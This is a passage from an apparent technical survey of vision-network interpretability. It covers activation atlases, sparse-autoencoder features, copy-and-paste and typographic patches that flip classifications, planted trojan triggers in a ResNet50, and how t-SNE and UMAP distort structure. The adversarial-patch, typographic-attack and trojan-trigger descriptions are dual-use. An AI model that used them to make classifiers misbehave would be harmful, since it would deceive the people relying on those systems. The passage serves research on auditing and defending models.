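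Superposition makes areas of the atlas with strong excitation and inhibition harder to interpret, because they may reflect interference between unrelated features. When the researchers trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers, networks with too few neurons showed both excitation and inhibition between unrelated inputs and outputs. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same images also had large attributions to many different features, as expected if the features were in superposition.

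### Tissue and cancer

Gustav and colleagues made their pathology atlases mostly from layer 14 of the model's 24 layers, because earlier layers contained mainly simple patterns and later ones became fragmented. Broad tissue types formed separate regions in the atlases, while subclasses of cancer overlapped. The projection alone probably didn't cause the overlap, since the pathologists also disagreed more about the subclasses in real images, but this comparison covers only four classification tasks.

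The model may still be able to distinguish the cancers despite the overlap, which Gustav and colleagues attribute partly to real similarities between the diseases and partly to the choice of a middle layer. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a final classification layer on top, so the atlases show what the model had already learned from tissue images in general.

### Sparse autoencoder features in DINOv2

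Recent maps of vision models often show SAE features. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images. They projected the decoder vectors with UMAP and coloured each feature by its importance for three tasks: classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. The features important for classification were spread widely over the map, while those for the other two tasks were more concentrated.

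Fel and colleagues' measurements in the original 768-dimensional space support what the map seemed to show. For each task, the 100 most important features had more similar directions than random features did and occupied fewer dimensions. The top 50 features for outlining objects all responded along edges and contours and formed a tight cluster on the map.

To study depth, *Into the Rabbit Hull* removed particular cues from images, such as by blurring away shadows, and recorded how the 100 most important features responded. A UMAP of these responses had three clusters, which the paper interprets as perspective lines, shadows, and changes between sharp and blurred texture. The responses were measured experimentally, but the division into three groups comes from the map, and some features responded to several cues. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which shares two authors with *Into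 the Rabbit Hull*, also found features for converging perspective lines that were active only in DINOv2. This supports the perspective-line group but not the division into three.

Some of the most important features for classification are active almost everywhere except on the object. When Fel and colleagues masked the rabbit in an image, one such feature for the "rabbit" class disappeared, so it depends on the rabbit even though it is active elsewhere. A heatmap might suggest that the network relies on the grass, so a label based only on where the feature is active would be wrong.

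Closeness on the map is also a weak guide to which features occur together. How often two features were active together had a correlation of only 0.28 with how similar their directions were. Some related features, such as those for white and black shirts, point in nearly opposite directions, so a map based on the angle between directions treats them as maximally different.

### Features for images and text

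Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, mapped SAE features of CLIP and three other models that process both images and text. Nearly all the frequently used features were active for only images or only text, but many of their directions were little better than chance when used to classify inputs as one or the other. Papadimitriou and colleagues explain the discrepancy by the SAE's cutoff, which keeps only the strongest features and can consistently exclude one kind of input.

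They also trained five SAEs, each with 4,096 features, on the same activations from one model, SigLIP2, using different random starting points. The average similarity between matched features was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most used, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation. Retraining the SAE could therefore change most of the points on such a map, though the most important ones would remain. The less used features can still be meaningful, and some responded to yaks or Valentine's Day hearts.

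The number of points devoted to a subject also depends on the SAE's training data. When Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the ratio of images to text from 5:1 to 1:5, the SAE learned more features for whichever was more common. The most-used features looked similar across the resulting maps.

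## Using atlases to find image patches that change a classification

An atlas can suggest that a network relies on the wrong evidence for a class. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues tested a few such suggestions on InceptionV1 by pasting small pictures into photographs and checking whether the top class changed. They chose the pictures by comparing pairs of related classes, such as "grey whale" and "great white shark".

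### Comparing two classes on one plot

A comparison plot includes only activation vectors with a large attribution to at least one of the two classes. t-SNE sets only the vertical position, and the horizontal position is the difference in attribution:

$$x = a_{\text{shark}} - a_{\text{whale}}$$

The table uses made-up attributions.

| Pattern | Attribution to "grey whale" | Attribution to "great white shark" | Horizontal position |
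|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled grey skin | 1.8 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Open water | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Teeth in a pink mouth | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Water strongly supports both classes but lands near the middle because it hardly helps tell them apart. Patterns at the far right are the most promising to paste into a photograph of a whale, since they should raise the shark's logit much more than the whale's.

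### The baseball and the shark

On the shark side of the plot, one picture resembled both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. A similar picture appeared in the "great white shark" atlas at mixed5b, where it supported several kinds of ball, most strongly "baseball". When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

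An example with made-up logits shows why the patch's size matters. Suppose the photograph starts with logits of 12 for the whale, 10 for the shark and 3 for the baseball. Each position that the baseball covers adds 1 to the shark's logit and 2 to the baseball's. If it covers three positions, the shark leads with 13, against 12 for the whale and 9 for the baseball. If it covers eight, the baseball leads with 19, against 18 for the shark.

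Carter and colleagues call this a "multi-use" feature, a detector that responds to very different things that look alike. They found another by comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver". The scuba side of the plot showed something round, shiny and metallic that strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network seems to use its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. Adding a locomotive to a snorkeling photograph shifted the classification towards "scuba diver".

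The plot for "frying pan" and "wok" had noodles on the wok side. Noodles lowered the score for "frying pan" less than the other patches lowered the scores for their original classes, which fits their position nearer the centre of the plot. The cause is probably different too, since noodles don't look like a wok. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs show noodles in woks more often than in frying pans.

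### The test on 1,000 photographs

For each comparison, Carter and colleagues tried ten patches on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the top class to the intended one in about two in five images. The rate rose to about half when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size. Some of this increase comes from making more attempts at each image.

Any patch also hides part of the photograph, and covering a whale's head could change the classification by itself. Carter and colleagues therefore compared each patch with one made of random noise. This control accounts for the effect of covering part of the photograph, but not for the possibility that adding any recognizable object would change the classification. Pasting in unrelated objects, such as a teapot, would test that.

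They tested only one network. They warn that many comparisons reveal no such patches and that some pictures on the plots have no effect when pasted into an image. Their patches are also much less reliable than adversarial patches, which a program optimizes to force a chosen class. They expect a different method would work better for a systematic search.

### From a working patch to a conclusion about the map

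A patch experiment gives stronger evidence than an attribution because only the patch changes in the photograph, so the patch must have caused any change in class. But the experiment doesn't show which property of the patch matters. If the patch is a baseball, the network might respond to its stitching, round shape or white leather. Testing a baseball with the stitching painted over would help separate these explanations.

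A working patch also does not show that t-SNE arranged the vectors well. The horizontal positions come directly from the attributions, so t-SNE cannot distort them. A list of pictures sorted by the difference in attribution might have suggested the same baseball. A person could also guess without any map that noodles make "wok" more likely, although few people would guess the baseball.

The experiments provide even less evidence about how many such cues a map misses. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and the article presents three. Suppose a network had 200 misleading cues, and researchers used a map to pick ten candidates, four of which changed the classification. The success rate would be 40%, but the map would have revealed only 2% of the cues. Measuring this share requires a network whose misleading cues are already known.

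### Patches from descriptions of neurons

Descriptions of single neurons can suggest patches too. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognizes scenes. For each neuron, they marked the image areas with the highest 0.5% of activations. A program then searched for a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that described those areas in terms of a set of 1,105 concepts people had outlined in the images.

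The program scores a formula by dividing the area that the formula and the neuron both cover by the total area that they cover together. If the neuron covers 100 pixels, the formula covers 300 and they share 50, the score is 50/350, or 0.14. Formulas of up to ten concepts averaged 0.099, compared with 0.059 for single concepts, so even the longer formulas matched the neurons only loosely.

They were still good enough to suggest some image edits that changed the classification. One neuron that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into an image of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron supported "swimming hole" and responded to water that wasn't blue. Making the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto".

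The blue water also caused several other networks trained on the same photographs to misclassify images, which suggests a bias in the data. The igloo did not have this effect on other networks, so its effect seems to be specific to one network. A very small igloo had no effect, but otherwise its size and position made little difference.

Mu and Andreas present these as individual examples and do not report a success rate over many photographs. They warn against treating the formulas as causal proof. The formulas can only use concepts in the annotated dataset. For example, the dataset had no label for rails, so the program described a neuron for vertical rails as responding to cradles, buses and fire escapes.

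### Written labels and CLIP

With CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the patch can be a word. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports neurons that respond to a concept both as a picture and in writing. OpenAI's example is a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs.

To measure how often text changes a classification, Goh and colleagues wrote the same text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images. The text changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted a success when the top class changed to the intended class. Without the text, 74.2% of the images were classified correctly.

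| Text | Intended class | How they found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | trying class names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

The highest success rate for any text was 97%, which *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes as competitive with optimized adversarial patches, although the two were tested on different models. Inspecting neurons turned up "meow" and the dollar signs, which trying class names would have missed. Carter made activation atlases of CLIP early in the project, but these texts did not come from them.

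Inspecting individual neurons can also miss things a model has learned. OpenAI's researchers note that CLIP can often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, but they found no neuron for the city. They suspect that the information lies in a direction or a more complex structure in activation space.

Later work tested written labels more widely. *SCAM* (2025) compares three versions of photographs of objects: with handwritten labels, with the labels removed, and with digital text. Digital text had much the same effect as handwriting, so automated tests that use it are a reasonable substitute for real labels. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies the same problem in household robots, reports that accuracy fell by 26% on average across 99 models.

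In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) also traced the effect to particular attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a transformer. They ranked the heads by how much of their attention went to text in an image, then switched off those that made the model more vulnerable, stopping before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. Switching off at most about a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 31 points, depending on the model and dataset.

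Hufe and colleagues also varied how much these heads attended to the image, and found that written words affected the classification more when attention was higher. This experiment identifies part of the mechanism, whereas pasting a word onto an image shows only that the input matters. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that ranking heads by attention becomes less reliable in deeper models. It instead splits each head's output into sparse components and estimates their causal effects without labelled images.

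Removing individual neurons can be less effective. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), researchers trained a classifier on images with written text that gave away the class, then used automatic descriptions to find neurons that responded to text. The classifier's accuracy was 58.8% on images with misleading text and 69.9% on images without it. Removing the text neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, less than half of the difference.

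### Automating the search for patches

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. Their method, SNAFUE, looks for real images that make a classifier mistake one chosen class for another:

1. Optimize synthetic patches that cause the mistake.
2. Record the classifier's activation vectors for these patches and for 265,457 real images.
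3. Select the 300 real images whose vectors point in the most similar directions to those of the synthetic patches, leaving out any that the classifier already associates with the intended class.
4. Paste each one at random positions into 50 photographs, and keep the ten that raise the probability of the intended class most.

The search takes place in the original activation space, so it doesn't need a map. It reproduced all nine copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of, including the three from the atlas article. The search used ResNet18 instead of InceptionV1, and in most cases its patches had features similar to the originals. This partly answers the concern that Carter and colleagues tested only one network.

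SNAFUE also allowed a much larger test. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Casper and colleagues targeted the five classes that the network most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 resulting patches, 6.9% worked on at least half of the photographs. Even when they pasted in pieces of photographs of the intended class itself, only 10.4% worked that often.

The method was much less successful for unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to turn ten kinds of clothing into ten traffic-related classes, only one patch in 1,000 worked on at least half of the photographs. Carter and colleagues compared related classes, where such patches are easiest to find, so their success rate would probably be lower for arbitrary pairs.

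Some of SNAFUE's patches reflect associations in the training data, as the noodles seem to. For example, patches showing young children made the network classify a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. Other patches seem to reflect confusion within the network, such as those showing red and orange cars, which pushed the network toward classifying images as fiddler crabs.

Another method searches for multi-use neurons directly. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) estimated how each neuron affects CLIP's output through later layers and described this effect with a short list of words. Some neurons combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. The researchers used these overlaps to generate whole images containing concepts that misleadingly support the wrong class. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of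 images, so someone looking at a small sample could easily miss that effect.

Editing an image can also avoid the artificial edges of a pasted patch. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), people labelled components of a classifier's activations that seemed to represent irrelevant cues. A program then painted those cues into photographs. For "freight car", it added graffiti but no parts of a train. These edits changed the classifier's predictions.

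Sparse autoencoders allow similar tests on learned features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changes selected features inside a vision model to test hypotheses about what they do. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) changes the image instead. It starts with a blank image, restores pieces of the original in order of their estimated effect on a feature, and measures how quickly the feature's activation returns. Ordering the pieces by estimated effect worked better than ordering them by how active the feature was at each one.

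*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model for an initial screening of SAE features. The language model examines chest X-rays that activate a feature and rates the feature from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a misleading cue, such as a chest drain). A high rating marks the feature as suspicious, but only an intervention can show whether the classifier relies on it.

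### Planted flaws

Researchers can find out what a method misses by planting flaws in a network and asking people to find them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 classifier. A trojan makes the network give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger is present. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that produced "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the look of jelly beans, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that produced "cicada".

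The researchers tested nine ways of generating or finding images that might reveal the triggers. For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked well for the style triggers.

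Feature visualization with the Fourier parameterization, which atlases also use, did not convincingly succeed. Visualizing the output neuron with a different parameterization was among the better methods, so part of the problem may be how the program generates the images. Visualizing ten inner neurons that supported the wrong class worked less well than visualizing that class's output neuron.

The study did not test activation atlases, which show combinations of neurons instead of single ones. An atlas made from ordinary photographs would probably miss the smiley-face trojan, because those photographs would not contain the trigger. It might reveal the fork trojan, because forks appear in such photographs. Casper and colleagues caution that trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, so real flaws may be harder to find.

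A competition the following year used the same benchmark and required entrants to beat the best method's score of 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), written by the organizers and entrants, reports that one entry, an improved patch generator, set a new record. Entrants also had to name the triggers of four secret trojans without a list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

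Two of the five entries named all four, but both compared the altered network with an unaltered one, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model may not have. An entry that used a form of feature visualization found three, and SNAFUE found only the spoon. Together, the two studies produced methods that helped people find every patch and object trigger, but the style triggers remained difficult to find.

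## What a two-dimensional map must lose

t-SNE and UMAP sacrifice large distances to keep near neighbours together. In many datasets, however, a plane cannot preserve even the neighbours, whatever projection method draws the map. t-SNE also discards information that a plane could have shown, such as how distinct two clusters are and how extreme an outlier is.

### Why six neighbours do not fit

Suppose a layer has an activation vector for plain fur and six more vectors that each add a different pattern, such as grass, snow or an ear. If each pattern adds 0.9 at right angles to the others, the six vectors are 0.9 from the plain one and about 1.27 from one another. If vectors less than 1 apart count as neighbours, the plain vector has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other.

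If a point has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other, no two-dimensional map can show this faithfully. A faithful map would place neighbours less than some distance $r$ apart and all other pairs at least $r$ apart. The lines from the central point to its six neighbours form six angles that add up to 360°, so at least one angle is 60° or less. In the triangle formed by the centre and the two neighbours on either side of that angle, the side opposite the angle can't be longer than both of the other sides. Those sides are both shorter than $r$, so the two neighbours are less than $r$ apart, and the map wrongly shows them as neighbours of each other. Five neighbours do fit. If they form a regular pentagon with its corners $0.9r$ from the centre, adjacent corners are about $1.06r$ apart.

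A more lenient standard lets the two kinds of distance overlap, so that non-neighbours only have to be at least $0.5r$ apart. The centre can then have at most 25 neighbours that are not neighbours of one another, because discs of radius $0.25r$ around them don't overlap and all lie inside a disc of radius $1.25r$, which has 25 times the area of each. In $d$ dimensions the limit is $5^d$, so a point with 1,000 such neighbours needs at least five dimensions. The number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of neighbours.

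### The result for nearly all graphs

Snoeck and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They represent a dataset as a graph with a link between each pair of neighbours, and require non-neighbours to be at least $\alpha r$ apart on the map. For $n \geq 82$ points, all but a fraction $2^{-n/5}$ of the possible graphs need a dimension of at least

$$\frac{\log_2 n - 2}{2\log_2(8/\alpha)}$$

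The result covers curved and irregular spaces as well as flat ones, so it uses a broad definition of dimension called the doubling dimension. This is the smallest whole number $d$ such that $2^d$ balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball in the space. A plane has doubling dimension 3, because four discs of half the radius are too few to cover a disc but eight are enough.

The constants in the formula are loose. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula exceeds 3 only above $2^{20}$ points, or about a million, so it cannot rule out a plane for smaller datasets. Snoeck and colleagues prove a much stronger bound for ordinary flat space with $\alpha = 1$, where nearly all graphs need at least $n/15 - 1/4$ dimensions, which is more than 66 for 1,000 points.

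A typical graph links about half of all pairs, far more than the 15 or so neighbours per point that UMAP uses. If every point has the same small number of neighbours, the dimension of flat space required is no longer proportional to $n$, but for nearly all such graphs it still grows almost as fast as $\log n$. In a large random graph where every point has six or more neighbours, those neighbours are almost never linked to one another, so by the argument about six neighbours, a plane misrepresents the links around nearly every point.

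Clusters help only partly. Snoeck and colleagues also studied random graphs in which two points are linked with probability $p$ if they belong to the same cluster and $q$ if they don't. For $k$ clusters of equal size, the lower bound on the dimension is proportional to

$$(1-\xi)\log n + \xi\log(k/2), \qquad \xi = p - q + pq$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, $\xi$ is 0.89, so the dimension still grows with $n$, but much more slowly. A tenth of the pairs within each cluster are not neighbours, and the map still has to keep them apart. If $p = 1$, a map can put all the points of a cluster in the same position, and the bound depends only on the number of clusters. But if the map must also leave a gap between the distances of neighbours and non-neighbours ($\alpha > 1$), the dimension grows with $\log n$ even with $p = 1$, because two points in the same cluster usually have different neighbours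 in other clusters and so cannot share a position.

These results don't contradict the proofs that t-SNE keeps well-separated clusters apart, because those proofs don't cover how points are arranged within a cluster. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 random points on a sphere in 20 dimensions, none near the equator. t-SNE showed the two halves of the sphere as separate clusters. Li and Mossel coloured the points by another coordinate and found no order within either cluster.

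They also prove, by a counting argument, that any map of such data must place most points close to points that were originally far away. Suppose 10,000 points are all far from one another, as random points on a high-dimensional sphere are, and a square map of them is divided into a 50-by-50 grid of cells. At most 2,500 points can have a cell to themselves. The other 7,500 or more each share a cell with a point that was originally far away, and the two are now within 3% of the map's width of each other.

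### How t-SNE cancels a constant

t-SNE uses the original data only through the neighbour probabilities $p_{j|i}$. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two points, adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance gives

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

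The constant cancels, so the old scales $\sigma_i$ still produce the chosen perplexity. The program therefore selects them again, and every layout has the same loss as before. Bergam and colleagues call this property additive invariance and credit Lee and Verleysen with an earlier, independent study of it.

For any set of points and any positive $C$, there is another set whose squared pairwise distances are all larger by $C$. We can construct it by giving each point an extra coordinate of its own, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and zero for all others. Any two points then differ in two of the extra coordinates, which adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance.

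The silhouette score measures how much this weakens the clusters. For point $i$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s_i = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score of a dataset is the average over its points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters, about 0 when there is hardly any separation, and negative when clusters overlap.

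Suppose there are two clusters, and the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes them 101 and 109.

| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 109 |
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.44 |
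| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Weight of a point in the other cluster, relative to one in the same cluster (scale 1) | 0.018 | 0.018 |

In the original data, points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. After the change, all the distances are within 4% of one another. Given the same starting positions, t-SNE still draws the same plot, with the same gap between the clusters.

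Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is any chosen fraction of the original's but whose t-SNE layouts are exactly the same at every perplexity. They built such an "impostor" for measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the real one. Reducing the data with PCA before running t-SNE, as many people do, breaks the exact equality, but the researchers still found similar plots for datasets with very different cluster separation.

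The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each point's nearest neighbours stay the same. The plot correctly shows which points are nearest, but it doesn't reliably show how much nearer they are. A viewer would be wrong to treat the white space between two clusters as a measure of how different they are.

### Different plots from nearly identical data

t-SNE's probabilities also stay the same if all distances shrink by the same factor. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances of 1 and 9 and then dividing by 10,000 gives 1.0001 and 1.0009. Any dataset can be turned into a nearly equidistant one in this way without changing its plot. It follows that two datasets with almost identical distances can produce any two plots that t-SNE is able to draw. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by about 1%, and obtained strikingly different maps.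 They chose the changes deliberately, so a random disturbance would not produce a picture of someone's choosing. But when all distances are nearly equal, the plot depends entirely on very small differences.

If the distances between points are exactly equal, there is no structure to show. A plane can hold at most three equidistant points, and Li and Mossel prove that the best t-SNE layout for four or more puts them all at the same point.

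t-SNE can also create false gaps by cutting a continuous group in two. Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, studied the layouts that minimize the loss as the number of points grows. For data on a line, mapped to a line, they found one smooth solution and infinitely many equally good ones with jumps. They note that this fits t-SNE's tendency to split data in seemingly arbitrary places. Their proof doesn't extend to maps of high-dimensional data on a plane, where the limiting problem may have no solution. UMAP produces false gaps too. On the MNIST digits, *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that UMAP placed 1s far from 4s and 7s even though some of the images were similar.

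### Hidden outliers

The same cancellation hides outliers. Suppose a point lies at height $h$ above all the others, in a direction in which they do not vary. Its squared distance to each of them includes the same $h^2$, so its neighbour probabilities are the same whether $h$ is 10 or a million. These probabilities still pull the outlier towards the group, even though the other points' neighbour probabilities for it are almost zero.

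Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They prove that for large datasets this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 on any t-SNE map where the points have stopped moving. An outlier whose gap in the original data is a thousand times the diameter of the other points therefore appears at most about three diameters away on the map. In their experiments the ratio on the map rarely exceeded 0.2, and some outliers landed among the other points.

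Another test used a financial dataset of 5,050 records with 30 numbers each. Fifty records were fraudulent, and all fifty were outliers in the original 30-dimensional space. PCA kept most of them apart from the ordinary records, while t-SNE mixed them in.

An unusual activation may also look ordinary on a map, so it is safer to search for outliers using the distances between the original activations, as Bykov and colleagues did.

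### Poison points

A single badly placed point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them clearly. When they added one point at the average of the data, the separation disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

If each coordinate has a variance of 1, two points in the same cluster have a squared distance of about 4,000, because both deviate from the centre in every coordinate. The squared distance from a point to the centre of its cluster is only about 2,000. Unless the clusters are very far apart, the average of the whole dataset is almost as close, so the point added there becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point in both clusters, and t-SNE pulls them all towards it. Bergam and colleagues call such a point a hub. Hubs of this size need many dimensions.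 In a plane, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others, by the argument about angles.

The hub's share of the probability grows as the perplexity falls. At a perplexity of 1, all of a point's probability goes to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues construct two datasets for this case, one with a silhouette score of 0 and one with a score of 0.42. After they add a suitable point to each, t-SNE cannot distinguish the two. They have no such proof for ordinary perplexities, but in their experiments one point still disrupted the clusters in a dataset of 5,000.

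A language model's vectors were somewhat more resistant. The researchers took 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics, with each article represented by 1,024 numbers from the model RoBERTa. When they added 220 poison points, each a blend of a cluster centre and ten random articles, the silhouette score of the t-SNE map fell by about half. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not harm the clusters, because t-SNE absorbed them into the map. Adding points near the middle of the data can therefore change a map much more than adding a larger number far outside it.

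Clusters can also disappear from a t-SNE map when no points have been planted. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) gives examples from real datasets.

### What carries over to UMAP

Bergam and colleagues' proofs cover only t-SNE, but they ran some of the same tests on UMAP. The blood cells and their impostor again produced similar maps, although the clusters changed position. Tiny changes to equidistant points again produced very different pictures. A single poison point did less damage than in t-SNE, but several could still distort the clusters considerably. UMAP also hid distant outliers and tended to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edge.

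UMAP's formula suggests why the first result carries over. UMAP subtracts the distance to a point's nearest neighbour from each of that point's distances, so a constant added to all the distances cancels, though one added to their squares cancels only approximately.

The cancellation is exact for the distance used in the *Simple Activation Atlas* notebook, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose a vector has cosines of 0.8 and 0.2 with its two neighbours, so the distances are 0.2 and 0.8. If every vector gains an extra component of its own, equal in length to the original vector and at right angles to everything else, all the cosines halve and the distances become 0.6 and 0.9. UMAP subtracts the smaller distance from both, which leaves 0 and 0.6 in the first case and 0 and 0.3 in the second. The scale $\sigma_i$ also halves, so the edge weights stay the same.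 An atlas can therefore look identical whether the vectors in a region share most of their activations or only a small part.

### Invariance as protection against noise

Ignoring a constant can also be an advantage. Damrich and Kobak (2026), in *Stochastic non-metric MDS for noisy high-dimensional data*, explain that adding $d$ coordinates of pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$ increases every squared distance by nearly the same constant, about $2d\sigma^2$, which t-SNE cancels. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. When they sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimension increased, but the t-SNE plot still showed both clusters. On this view, the impostor is a dataset with real clusters and a lot of noise, and t-SNE correctly shows the clusters.

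t-SNE's protection against noise is limited because the noise does not add exactly the same amount to every pair's squared distance. Suppose two clusters are 10 apart, which contributes 100 to the squared distance between a point in one and a point in the other. A thousand noise coordinates with variance 1 add 2,000 on average, and the amount typically varies by about 89 from pair to pair. With 10,000 noise coordinates, the average is 20,000 and the variation is about 283. t-SNE removes the average but not the variation, which can change which points are nearest when there are enough noise coordinates.

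Damrich and Kobak measured a similar limit for multidimensional scaling (MDS), an older family of projection methods. One version fits the distances between points, and the other fits only the order of those distances. The researchers placed 99 points in three groups and added as many as a million noise coordinates. According to their theory, doubling the distance between the groups should let the first version handle four times as many noise coordinates and the second 16 times as many. Their simulations closely matched these predictions. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) likewise concludes that nearest neighbours can remain correct even when all distances are nearly equal. It also finds that common projection methods begin to fail at the noise level at which neighbours become random.

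Noise that varies in strength from point to point is harder to remove. It increases the squared distance between points $i$ and $j$ by roughly $N_i + N_j$, where $N_i$ is the squared length of the noise in point $i$. When t-SNE computes the probabilities for $i$, only $N_i$ cancels, so points with little noise seem close to all the others, much like a poison point. *Robust Inference of Manifold Density and Geometry by Doubly Stochastic Scaling* (2022) estimates each point's noise and corrects the distances. In an experiment in *Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise* (2025), such a correction more than tripled the share of correctly identified neighbours for neighbourhoods of up to 40 points.

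What counts as noise is less clear in a neural network. Most networks produce the same activation vector every time for the same photograph, so there is no measurement error to remove. The variation that t-SNE ignores may consist of many weak activations unrelated to the main pattern. If later layers use those activations, the map leaves out information that affects the output.

### Are real neighbourhoods easier to draw?

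The theorem about nearly all graphs counts every possible graph equally. In a typical graph, two points with a common neighbour are no more likely to be neighbours than any other pair. Real data are usually different, since two photographs that resemble a third often resemble each other. Snoeck and colleagues note that some graphs are easy to preserve in a few dimensions, including chains, rings and groups in which every point neighbours every other. A plane could show a layer's activations well if they mostly formed chains and compact groups, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they do.

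A plane still probably cannot preserve every neighbour in a layer, because a single point with six mutually separate neighbours makes that impossible. A layer that combines patterns freely, as in the example of fur, would have many such points. But a map with errors around only a few points would still be useful, and the theorem does not distinguish it from a map that is wrong almost everywhere. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what share of neighbourhoods a plane can preserve, and whether data on a smooth, low-dimensional surface are easier to map.

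## Measuring the distortion of a map and checking what it seems to show

A flat map of a layer almost always contains errors, and some maps contain many more than others. To count them, researchers compare each point's nearest neighbours in the original space with its nearest neighbours on the map. A false neighbour is close only on the map, and a missing neighbour is close only in the original space. False neighbours do more harm in an activation atlas, because the atlas averages the vectors that share a cell. Missing neighbours may only make similar pictures appear in two places.

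### Trustworthiness and continuity

The simplest score is recall, the share of each point's $k$ nearest original neighbours that are also among its $k$ nearest on the map. Recall treats a near miss and a gross error alike. Trustworthiness and continuity also take the size of each error into account. Let $r(i,j)$ be the rank of point $j$ among the neighbours of point $i$ in the original space, with 1 for the nearest, and let $\hat r(i,j)$ be its rank on the map. For $n$ points, with $k$ less than half of $n$,

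$$T(k) = 1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in F_i}\big(r(i,j)-k\big)$$

$$C(k) = 1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in M_i}\big(\hat r(i,j)-k\big)$$

$F_i$ is the set of false neighbours of point $i$, and $M_i$ is the set of its missing neighbours. Trustworthiness, $T$, falls when a point's false neighbours are far from it in the original space, and continuity, $C$, falls when its missing neighbours are far from it on the map.

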